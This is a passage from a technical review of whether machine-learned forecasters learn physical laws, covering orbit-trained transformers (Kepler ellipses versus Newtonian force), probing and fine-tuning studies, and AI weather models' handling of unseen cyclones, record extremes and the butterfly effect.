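Zhang and Gilpin recommend testing whether a forecaster can infer an unrecorded parameter or predict the motion beyond a bifurcation. Copying can't predict that motion, because the new type of motion doesn't occur in the context. The evidence so far suggests that current pretrained forecasters can't predict it either. Panda failed the food-chain test of Zhai and colleagues, and Hemmer and Durstewitz list tipping points among the cases that DynaMix handles badly.

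## Planetary orbits: accurate trajectories without a force law

A forecaster that copies from its context would predict a planet's motion well, because an undisturbed orbit repeats. Kepler's and Newton's methods also predict the orbit perfectly, so their forecasts are identical. Several groups have trained transformers on simulated orbits and tried to find out which method the networks use. Forecasts alone can't reveal this, so the researchers also examined how the networks learn new tasks and what their internal activations contain.

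### Continuing an ellipse and computing a force

Johannes Kepler found in the early 17th century that a planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus:

r = a(1 − e²)/(1 + e cos(θ − θ₀)).

Here r and θ are the planet's distance and direction from the sun. The constant a is half the ellipse's long axis, e is the eccentricity (zero for a circle), and θ₀ is the direction of closest approach. The line from the sun to the planet sweeps over equal areas in equal times, which determines where on the ellipse the planet is at each moment. An astronomer can fit these constants to past positions and calculate the planet's position on any date without any concept of force.

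Isaac Newton's law gives the acceleration at the present position x, measured from the sun:

d²x/dt² = −GMx/|x|³,

where M is the sun's mass and G the gravitational constant. To predict the orbit, one starts from the present position and velocity and lets a solver follow the acceleration step by step. The earlier part of the orbit is irrelevant.

For an undisturbed planet, the ellipse and Newton's law both give the exact trajectory indefinitely. Each description determines the other. For example, the planet's current distance r and speed v give the ellipse's semi-major axis a through 1/a = 2/r − v²/GM. A network that has fitted the ellipse therefore has enough information to compute the acceleration, whether or not it does so. If something disturbs the planet, it leaves the original ellipse but still follows Newton's law, so only the law continues to predict its motion.

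### Ten million solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a star 0.5 to 5 times the sun's mass. The planets did not attract one another, so every orbit was a perfect ellipse. The researchers recorded the planets' positions every week in half of the systems and every six months in the rest. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each 0.014 astronomical units (AU) wide, where one AU is the Earth's distance from the sun. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict which bins the planets' coordinates would fall into next.

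The model forecast new systems accurately, with an R² above 0.9999. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that repeats the last position. A hundred steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller. The test systems had new starting states and star masses, but they came from the same random generator as the training systems, so their planets still moved on undisturbed ellipses.

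### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues designed the inductive bias probe to test what else the transformer had learned. It examines how a network generalises from a few examples of a new task. A network that represents an orbit by its physical state should easily learn simple functions of that state. The test has five steps.

1. Define the state. For a planet and its star, it consists of six numbers: two masses, two components of the relative position and two of the relative velocity.
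2. Create 100 small tasks. In each task, the quantity to predict is a weighted sum of the six numbers with randomly drawn weights, and there are 100 labelled examples.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the transformer on each task, which means continuing to train its weights on the new examples.
4. Run all the copies on the same held-out inputs. For each pair of inputs x and x′, calculate how far apart the predictions are, d(x, x′) = average of (m(x) − m(x′))², where m is one copy and the average covers all 100.
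5. Calculate the same distances for an oracle, a simple model that learns the tasks from the true state.

The transformer's distances did not follow the diagonal when plotted against the oracle's, so the transformer did not generalise as the oracle does. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

This comparison was partly unfair to the transformer. A planet's mass has practically no effect on its own orbit, so the transformer could not infer it from the positions, while the oracle was given it. But Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where the mass ratio can be calculated from the bodies' distances to their common centre. They made the task easier by including two labelled points from every test orbit, but the results were still far from the diagonal.

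The probe also works for systems with a finite number of states, such as the board game Othello. It tests whether a fine-tuned network gives the same answer for move sequences that lead to the same board, and different answers for sequences that lead to different boards. A transformer that picked legal moves 99.9% of the time scored 0.70 on the first test and 0.62 on the second, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. It tended to give the same answer for different boards if they allowed the same next moves. This suggests that training had favoured the information needed to predict the next move, which may be less than the full state.

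### Force laws from the fine-tuned transformer

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer to predict force vectors on the orbits of the solar system's eight planets. They gave it the true vector at 1% of the points and had it predict the rest. Many of the predicted vectors had the wrong direction or length. An oracle that averaged the labels of the two labelled points with the most similar true states predicted the forces well, so the labels were sufficient for a model with access to the true state.

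In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in about 9,000 two-body systems. They drew five samples of 1,000 predictions and used PySR to search for a formula that fitted each sample. In the table, r is the distance, m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ is the star's mass. Each formula omits a constant factor.

| Sample | Formula for the force | Depends on distance? |
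|---|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45]/(1/r + m₂) | Yes |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) | No |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | No |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | Yes |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) | No |
| Oracle, all five samples | m₁m₂/r² | Yes |

The table shows that the fine-tuned network had no simple force law, since the same search found the right one from the oracle's predictions. Vafa and colleagues go further than the evidence supports when they conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and the same test set, so the network computed the same function each time. When no short formula fits a function well, a search can easily return a different bad formula for every sample.

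They also gave three language models from 2025 an orbit and ten of its 450 force values, without saying the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this result doesn't show how well current ones would do.

### Bins, noise and the length of the context

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the network's design, beginning with the 7,000 bins. The transformer represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers. These are random before training, so neighbouring bins start out as unrelated as distant ones, and the network has to learn their order from the data.

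To test whether the transformer of Vafa and colleagues had learned a map of space, Liu and colleagues used a linear probe, a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers fitted by least squares to reproduce a known quantity. The best weighted sums reproduced the x and y coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Over the range from −50 to 50 AU, that means a typical error of about 11 AU, more than Saturn's distance from the sun. Liu and colleagues argue that the network can't calculate distances or forces without a good map. But the same network forecast positions very precisely, so it must have represented them precisely in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map could be nonlinear.

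In a simpler experiment with sine waves, the quality of the map followed the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33/D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training samples. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. With 7,000 bins, the gains from more data eventually slowed, and reducing the number of bins to 128 helped far more.

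Continuous coordinates avoid the problem, but Vafa and colleagues had found worse forecasts with them. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating in a rollout. In their simulations, planets predicted from continuous coordinates often fell into the sun or flew away. They solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict from imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates outperformed bins at every training set size they tried.

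They then varied the length of the context. A Newtonian forecast needs only two past positions, because for a small step Δt,

x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) − Δt² GMx(t)/|x(t)|³.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with contexts of two to 100 positions. They used linear probes throughout each network to look for the force and for the constants of the ellipse, which are the lengths of its two axes and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector. This vector points along the long axis and gives the eccentricity. The table shows the approximate R² of the best probes.

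| Context | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

As the context length increased between these values, the force became steadily harder to read from the model and the ellipse became easier. Liu and colleagues conclude that a short context produces a Newtonian model and a long context produces a Keplerian one. The difference is one of degree, since an R² of 0.9 is still fairly high.

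Two positions were enough only because GM was 1 in every simulated system. If the star's mass varied, as it did in the simulations of Vafa and colleagues, the same two positions could be followed by different third positions, and the network would need a longer context to infer the mass. Their simulations also recorded positions only every six months, which makes a local calculation even harder. A planet in the Earth's orbit appears at only two points, on opposite sides of the sun, so a few consecutive samples don't reveal its acceleration.

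### Better forecasts from the less mechanistic model

In this experiment, the networks with longer contexts extrapolated more accurately in time, but their representations were further from Newton's law. Choosing the network with the most accurate forecasts would therefore have meant rejecting the one that represented the force most clearly.

Liu and colleagues attribute the better forecasts to the ellipse's robustness to noise. If each position is off by 0.01 and the samples are 0.2 time units apart, as in their data, a velocity calculated from two positions is off by about 0.07, or 7% of the speed of a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1. A fit to 100 positions averages out most of this error. But astronomers who use Newton's law also fit the starting state to many observations. The shorter context may have made the estimate of the present state less accurate, so the result doesn't show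 that a force law forecasts worse than an ellipse when both use the same data.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They trained orbit transformers to predict a physical quantity alongside the next position. Predicting angular momentum, which stays constant on an undisturbed orbit, reduced the mean squared error of long forecasts from 1.08 AU² for the unmodified network to 0.14 AU². Predicting the force raised the error to 4.88 AU², but that increase may be due to chance, because each version was trained only three times and the results for the force and unmodified versions varied widely between runs.

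### What fine-tuning and linear probes reveal

Fine-tuning shows how a network learns a new task, but it also changes the network. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that this is why Vafa and colleagues found no force law. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe on the unchanged network. On 50 test sets from outside the training distribution, the forces predicted by the probe had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ones, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. A linear probe applied directly to the input positions reached 0.45, so some of the first probe's accuracy came from the network. The neurons that changed most during fine-tuning represented speed and distance less clearly afterwards.

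Fine-tuning can also teach a network something it did not learn from forecasting. Internò and colleagues tested networks that forecast a simulated supernova badly. A linear probe for the internal energy had a correlation of only about 0.2, but after fine-tuning the correlation was 0.71.

In their orbit comparison, the fine-tuning data contained only stars of one solar mass, following Vafa and colleagues, while the probe's data apparently covered the range of masses used in the original training. This difference weakens the comparison because it may explain some of the gap between 0.91 and 0.05. Updating only the last layer gave a correlation of 0.65.

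Christou and colleagues used linear probes and got a very different result. On four versions of their transformer, a probe for the acceleration had a normalised error of about 0.99, roughly what a probe that always returned zero would get. Both results can be right, because these networks trained on 100,000 orbits instead of ten million, used coordinates relative to the star, and mostly forecast less well. But it is too early to say that forces generally become readable in a transformer trained on orbits.

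Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) points out that a model may not use a quantity that a probe extracts, or may use one that no linear probe can find. A readable state also doesn't imply a correct rule of motion. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) added noise to the next-state predictions of an exact simulator of a pole balanced on a moving cart. Probes still read the state perfectly, but a controller that planned with the simulator did worse.

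The force may be readable partly because of the task itself. Rearranging the two-position formula above gives the force as a weighted sum of three successive positions, so a network that receives two of them and predicts the third makes the force almost readable, whatever its method. This can't explain an R² of 0.999 by itself, because the time step was too coarse. On the tightest and most eccentric orbits, the planet passes the star at a distance of 0.1 and travels several times that distance in a single step.

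Testing whether a network uses a quantity requires changing that quantity and watching the output, as the logistic-map researchers did with the growth rate. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) did this with three video generators. It found the direction in each network's activations that corresponds to rightward motion. When the activations were shifted along that direction, objects that would have rolled left often rolled right. The equivalent test for an orbit would shift the activations along the force direction and check whether the next position moves by Δt² times the change in acceleration. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Internò and colleagues ran this test, so the probes don't show whether their networks compute orbits from forces.

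### Whether fitting an ellipse is a failure

Liu and colleagues consider accurate prediction necessary but not sufficient for a scientific model. In their view, a network that fits ellipses has effectively memorised its training distribution, whereas a force law could also predict unfamiliar situations. They present the claim about force laws as speculation and did not test it.

A model that fits an ellipse to an orbit does not seem to have memorised the data. A hundred positions contain 200 coordinates, but if GM is known, four numbers are enough to reproduce them all and continue the orbit. Fitting an ellipse also works for orbits that were not in the training data. The Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points along the ellipse's long axis, stays constant because of the inverse-square law. Under most other laws of attraction, the axis would rotate.

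*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* proposes that a system understands a property of its target if it contains an internal model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable predictions. On this account, understanding comes in degrees, and a system understands more if its model is compact and works under many conditions. A network that fits ellipses therefore understands the positions of undisturbed planets. Newton's law provides more understanding, because one short formula also covers comets that never return, planets that disturb each other and a ball thrown on Earth.

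Every orbit in the training data was an undisturbed ellipse, so a force law could not have given better forecasts than a perfect ellipse fit. Fitting an ellipse was therefore a correct solution to the training task, although it fails if the goal is to find the force or predict the effect of a disturbance.

### A push or a third body

Disturbing the planet can distinguish the two methods. Suppose a planet circles the sun at 1 AU and a sudden push makes it 10% faster. By the formula for 1/a, its new orbit has a = 1/(2 − 1.21) = 1.27 AU. The planet moves out to 1.53 AU after about eight and a half months, while the old ellipse still puts it at 1 AU. A Newtonian network that uses two past positions makes one wrong prediction, because the push has not yet affected the recorded positions, and is right from then on. A network that fits an ellipse to 100 weekly positions is still using some from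 before the push almost two years later.

A network could pass a single-push test without learning a force law, because the planet's new orbit is also an ellipse and the network could fit it using only the latest few positions. Adding a third body is a harder test, since its changing pull means that no fixed ellipse fits for long. But if the training data leave out the pull between planets, even a network that had learned the sun's pull perfectly would fail.

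In a fairer version of the test, the tester would supply the third body's pull. If that pull gives the planet an acceleration g, the tester adds gΔt² to each predicted position before feeding it back to the network. In a network that computes the sun's force from the latest two positions, each change carries over correctly into the next step, at least when the steps are small. A network that fits one ellipse to a long history would treat the changes as noise, and its predictions would move back towards the old orbit.

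None of the four orbit studies pushed a planet or simulated planets that attract each other. Christou and colleagues came closest by testing changed orbits. In the version that performed best on more eccentric orbits, the error rose from 0.09 to 0.76 AU² at an eccentricity of 0.75, still within the training range. They also added three planets to systems that had contained only one. The planets did not affect each other, so each still followed its own ellipse, but the error of all four versions exceeded 100 AU², compared with 97 AU² for repeating the last position. The masses also changed in this test, but the failure suggests that the networks had not learned that each planet's motion depended only on its star.

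Researchers in other fields have run push tests. *Physics-Informed Causal Reasoning for Nonstationary Robot Dynamics* (2026) simulates pairs of robot-arm movements with the same history and applies an extra torque to a joint in one of them. It compares the predicted change in acceleration with the true one through the ratio

gain = ⟨Δa_pred, Δa_true⟩/‖Δa_true‖²,

which is 1 if the response has the right size along the true direction and 0 if the model ignores the torque. The same score would work for a pushed planet. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) goes a step further and changes an object's velocity inside the network, then compares the rollout with a simulation of the same change. Video generators have done badly on tests of this kind. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) tested nine of them and found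 that they rarely produced the right consequences when the researchers altered the physical situation.

An orbit transformer could fail a push test even with a usable force law, if the push left it with a poor estimate of where the planet is. A transformer that Vafa and co-workers had earlier trained on taxi routes through Manhattan failed in this way. They found that its routes implied a nonsensical street map, with many more errors when they forced detours. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of that network and found an accurate map. When they changed the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to its destination, the network chose the right final turn in at least one case for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, which is evidence that it uses the map. Under forced detours, it made an illegal move on 25.6% of rides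 because its record of the taxi's position became weak and noisy in unfamiliar situations.

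## Weather models: storms and disturbances absent from the training record

For most of the systems so far, a tester could run the true equations from any starting state and compare the results with the model's predictions. Nobody can do that with the atmosphere, because it has only one history, the measurements have gaps, and the physics-based models used for comparison contain errors of their own.

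Most learned weather models are next-step networks that take the state of the whole atmosphere and predict the state 6 to 24 hours later. A rollout extends the forecast to ten days or more. The networks are usually trained on ERA5, a reanalysis that reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physics-based model. ERA5 gives temperature, wind, pressure and humidity on a global grid with cells about 28 km wide. Training typically covers 1979 to about 2017, and the tests use later years. A common score is the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal weather, and forecasters usually call a forecast skilful while the correlation exceeds 0.6.

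Most weather in the later years is familiar, although the atmosphere as a whole does not repeat itself. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that forecasting by finding a past match would take about 10³⁰ years of records. A learned model with forty years of data therefore can't be copying global states the way a forecaster copies from its context. But a single front or storm resembles many earlier ones, and unusual events hardly affect a global average. Tropical cyclones, for example, occupy about 0.5% of the grid points in climate simulations.

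### Removing the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) made an event unfamiliar to a model by removing similar events from its training data. A gray swan is a physically possible event that is absent from the record. The researchers used FourCastNet, an early learned model that takes less computation to train than its successors, and prepared five training sets.

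| Training set | Snapshots removed |
|---|---|
| Full | None |
| No strong cyclones | All with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics (25% of the data) |
| Random | A random 25%, sparing the strong cyclones |
| No strong cyclones in the western Pacific | All with a pressure below 988 hPa there |
| No strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | All with a pressure below 988 hPa there |

Lower pressure means a stronger storm. In ERA5, 988 hPa corresponds roughly to a Category 3 cyclone and 970 hPa to Category 5, the strongest class. The researchers trained five networks on each set and tested all 25 on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa. They ran each forecast from 51 slightly different starting states.

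The networks trained on full or randomly thinned data predicted the strengthening fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. The networks trained without strong cyclones did much worse. When their forecasts began a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, the predicted storm strengthened for about a day, then much more slowly, and its pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecasts began a day after that point, the networks started from a real state outside their training range and predicted that the storm would weaken back into that range. A forecaster would have seen a moderate storm and no sign of an error.

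The usual scores did not reveal this failure. All three kinds of network were about equally accurate for global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones. They even predicted the tracks of the strongest storms about equally well, because the large-scale winds that steer cyclones are not rare.

The reduced training set still contained pressures below 988 hPa in mid-latitude storms. These storms did not help, presumably because they draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour. Strong tropical cyclones in other oceans did help. Networks trained without any from the western Pacific still predicted strengthening for all 13 storms tested there, and matched the networks trained on the full data for three of them.

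The researchers also checked a basic law of cyclones, the balance between pressure and wind:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV.

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the speed of the circling wind, g gravity and f the effect of the Earth's rotation. The storms in ERA5 satisfy this equation. FourCastNet's forecasts violated it within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the network had trained on strong cyclones. The network could therefore predict a Category 5 storm reasonably well while violating the equation, so a lack of examples, rather than this violation, explains its failure on Category 5 storms absent from its training data.

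### Record rain in Dubai

Later models have shown the same ability to transfer storms between regions. In April 2024, the area around Dubai received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, almost twice the area's maximum of 33 mm in the training data. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that two learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, had predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. The physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) also predicted the event well.

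The training data included similar storms elsewhere in the northern hemisphere, with up to 126 mm of rain. To test whether GraphCast depended on them, the researchers capped the rainfall in those storms at 30 mm, left the Dubai data unchanged and trained the model further. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm, while its forecast of the winds and pressures remained good. The researchers call this use of distant storms translocation, as opposed to extrapolation from weaker local storms.

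This experiment is less conclusive than deleting the storms would have been, because the capped data falsely show very moist air producing no more than 30 mm of rain. A model able to learn a correct general rule for rainfall would have learned the cap too. The result does show that GraphCast applies what it learns about rain in one region to another. Separately, GraphCast underpredicted the five heaviest comparable storms of 2020 to 2023. These brought 90 to 100 mm of rain, but its five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, although the training data contained even heavier storms. Part of that shortfall comes from blurring, since training penalises a sharp patch of rain in slightly the wrong place more than a smooth one.

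### Disturbing a calm atmosphere

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, ran the kind of push test that the orbit studies lacked. They started Pangu-Weather, a learned model, from the average state of a season, x̄, which is smoother than the weather on any real day. The network N would normally move away from this state, so they subtracted that drift at every step:

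x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f.

With no disturbance, the atmosphere stays at x̄. To disturb it, the researchers either applied a steady push f or changed the starting state locally.

| Disturbance | Response |
|---|---|
| Steady heating of part of the tropics by 0.1 °C a day | The wind pattern known from theory, and waves that spread into both hemispheres |
| A winter low in the upper air over the western Pacific | A travelling group of storms with fronts |
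| A low at mid-height, with no wind | Wind that first blows into the low, then turns to circle it |
| A weak summer low over the subtropical Atlantic | A hurricane, if the low was deeper than about 5 hPa |

The effects of a local disturbance spread outwards gradually, although Hakim and Masanam had expected them to reach the whole globe at once because nothing in the training prevented it. The low without wind is the strongest test, since outside the tropics wind and pressure are nearly always close to balance. After one hour the air was moving towards the low at about 5 metres per second. After six hours the Earth's rotation had turned the wind until it blew almost along the lines of equal pressure, about as quickly as theory predicts. When the researchers removed all water vapour from the hurricane experiment, the storm decayed, as it should.

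These are qualitative successes, because the researchers did not run a physics-based model from the same states. The hurricane experiment began with weak lows, which are common in the training data, so its result doesn't conflict with FourCastNet's failure on unseen intensities.

A more recent method searches for disturbances that produce extreme results. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, adjusted the starting state of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until the storm moved west towards the US coast in a weather model. The changes were small, but the resulting storm had a central pressure more than 20 hPa below that of Hurricane Sandy, which took a similar path in 2012. No observation can confirm that such a storm is possible. The search could find starting states that produce extreme storms only because of the model's errors, so the result should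 be checked with a second, independent model.

### Do tiny errors grow fast enough?

In the Lorenz system, a sufficiently precise measurement could in principle extend a forecast as far as one likes. The atmosphere seems to have a fixed limit, because it contains motions of many sizes and the small ones change fastest. Suppose an error takes one day to spread from eddies 500 km wide to eddies 1,000 km wide, and each step down to half the size takes 0.63 times as long. An error that starts in arbitrarily small eddies then reaches the largest size after

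1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + … = 1/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 days.

In detailed simulations of the real atmosphere, errors grow first in storm clouds and reach the planet's largest weather patterns after about two weeks. Measuring ever smaller eddies would never extend forecasts beyond a finite limit. Meteorologists call this limit the butterfly effect, although people often use the name for any chaos.

Selz and Craig's *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (2023) found that Pangu-Weather could not. Tiny starting errors grew far too slowly, wrongly suggesting that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. Their 2026 follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, added five newer models and gave each a starting error a thousandth the size of the usual uncertainty. Errors grew quickly at first in only some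 of the models, where the growth came from numerical noise and, for some, depended on the type of processor. All the runs started on the same day in June 2021, but they covered the whole globe and many kinds of weather. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports a partial improvement in four recent probabilistic models. Errors in these models spread correctly to larger scales but still don't grow rapidly enough at first.

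A learned model's failure to reproduce the butterfly effect does little harm to today's forecasts. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the effect becomes dominant only once errors in the starting conditions fall to about a tenth of their present size. But the failure would badly mislead someone who used the model to estimate how much forecasts could improve with better observations.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing error growth to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. Pangu-Weather consists of four separately trained networks, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Run on its own, the 24-hour network was skilful for 9.3 days, but its errors grew slowly. The one-hour network had rapid error growth resembling the butterfly effect, but it was skilful for only 2.0 days. The researchers found the same trade-off in a version of the Lorenz-96 model with eight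 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at coarse time steps, forecast them about seven times more accurately than one trained on all the variables at the finest step, but its largest Lyapunov exponent was only about an eighth of the true value.

The difference between the two Pangu networks may also arise because the one-hour network takes 24 steps to cover a day, adding error at each step, while the 24-hour network takes only one. At the smallest scales, the one-hour network's forecasts also spread apart by more than real weather could, so some of that fast growth in spread is probably an artefact.

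The same study trained networks to run the weather backwards. One trained on ERA5 data was skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Solving the physical equations backwards would make small errors grow explosively, as with the reversed Lorenz equations. A network that avoids this has learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere, and that smoothness seems to be an advantage for forecasting large-scale weather.

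### Keeping a physical core

A hybrid model uses physics for part of the calculation. NeuralGCM, for example, uses a conventional solver for the equations of large-scale air motion and a neural network for small-scale processes such as clouds, rain and radiation. It was among the models that failed Selz and Craig's test, perhaps because the fastest error growth begins in storm clouds, which its neural network handles. Its grid was also about three times as coarse as those of most of the other models.

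The physical core of a hybrid model might help more with unseen storms, since its equations remain valid at any wind speed. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) consider hybrids promising for this reason in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. But a cyclone's strengthening depends on heat released by condensation, which the neural network represents, so the network would still have to extrapolate. In their cyclone study, Sun and colleagues warn against assuming, without a rigorous demonstration, that hybrids do better.

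### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues tested the purely learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on events beyond their training range, without retraining them, and compared them with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. They counted an event as a record if it was more extreme than every value for the same place and calendar month in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, with each grid cell and time counted separately.

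Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most forecast lengths, and all three learned models predicted wind better. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors than the learned models at nearly every forecast length. The learned models predicted temperatures that were too low for hot records and too high for cold records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a soft cap on predictions near the most extreme value in the training data.

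Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, reply that the comparison was unfair. The learned models were trained on squared error or similar losses, so they predict an average over possible outcomes, as some pretrained forecasters do when their forecasts go flat, while HRES predicts one possible outcome. Even a perfect forecast of the average would produce the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found. If temperatures follow a bell curve and the forecast explains 90% of their variance, it will predict an average of 9 degrees above normal for days that turn out 10 degrees above, and 18 for days that turn out 20 above. The shortfall grows from 1 degree to 2 even though nothing caps the forecast.

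Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. They tested two learned models from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record heat in 2022. They also included a statistically corrected version of the ECMWF ensemble, since weather services rarely issue raw forecasts. The Brier score in the table is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities.

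| | ECMWF | ECMWF, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score over ECMWF, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

The physics-based ensemble missed far more records entirely. The statistical correction fixed this, but the corrected forecasts then predicted records too often.

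The ranking also depends on which dataset is used to score the forecasts. These figures use ECMWF's operational analysis, its best estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast. That analysis contains 795,818 heat records for the year and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. When Wessel and colleagues scored the same forecasts against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble did better on records at some times of day. When they used measurements from 5,778 weather stations, both learned models again did better, by 7% to 19%.

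The reply leaves some of the earlier evidence unexplained. Zhang and colleagues had also shifted each model's forecasts up and down by a common factor, which should offset much of the muting caused by averaging. HRES still identified records more reliably than GraphCast. The two studies also used different models, and the newer ones may simply be better.

Neither study provides much evidence about extrapolation in the strict sense. A temperature that breaks the March record in one place may be ordinary there in July, or ordinary a few hundred kilometres away in March. A model can predict it by translocation, as GraphCast did in Dubai. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out a limit on extrapolation. The results show only that any such limit does not currently make the learned forecasts of record heat worse than the physics-based ones.

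### Cyclone forecasts in 2025 and 2026

The newest models predict cyclone tracks very well, but until recently they predicted cyclone strength badly. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested learned ensembles on 178 cyclones. For 2025, it could compare the predicted positions of 41 storms. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, did better than ECMWF's ensemble on about 90% of them, and GenCast, the model behind WeatherGen, did better on 78%. Both models underestimated the strongest winds.

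Wind and pressure varied together realistically. The rank correlation between a storm's strongest wind and its lowest pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, against −0.88 in ECMWF's analysis. This is a looser test than the balance that FourCastNet violated, because rank correlation measures only whether storms with lower pressure tend to have stronger winds.

Some of the weakness comes from the training data, because ERA5 underestimates the winds in cyclones. Google DeepMind worked with the US National Hurricane Center and others to address this. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes their model, WeatherNext Cyclones, which they trained on global weather analyses and records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, including their maximum winds. In 2023 and 2024, its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 230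 km on average, compared with 335 km for GenCast and 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. It also predicted wind strength more accurately than HAFS, a US physics-based model built for hurricanes. On average, its forecasts of track and strength were as accurate as those the leading operational models made at least a day later.

The model still receives only coarse global weather data as input, so those data evidently contain more information about a storm's strength than earlier models extracted. But its training records include many of the strongest cyclones ever observed, so its success doesn't show that it could predict a stronger one. Testing that would require repeating the withholding experiment with the strong storms removed from both the weather analyses and the cyclone records.
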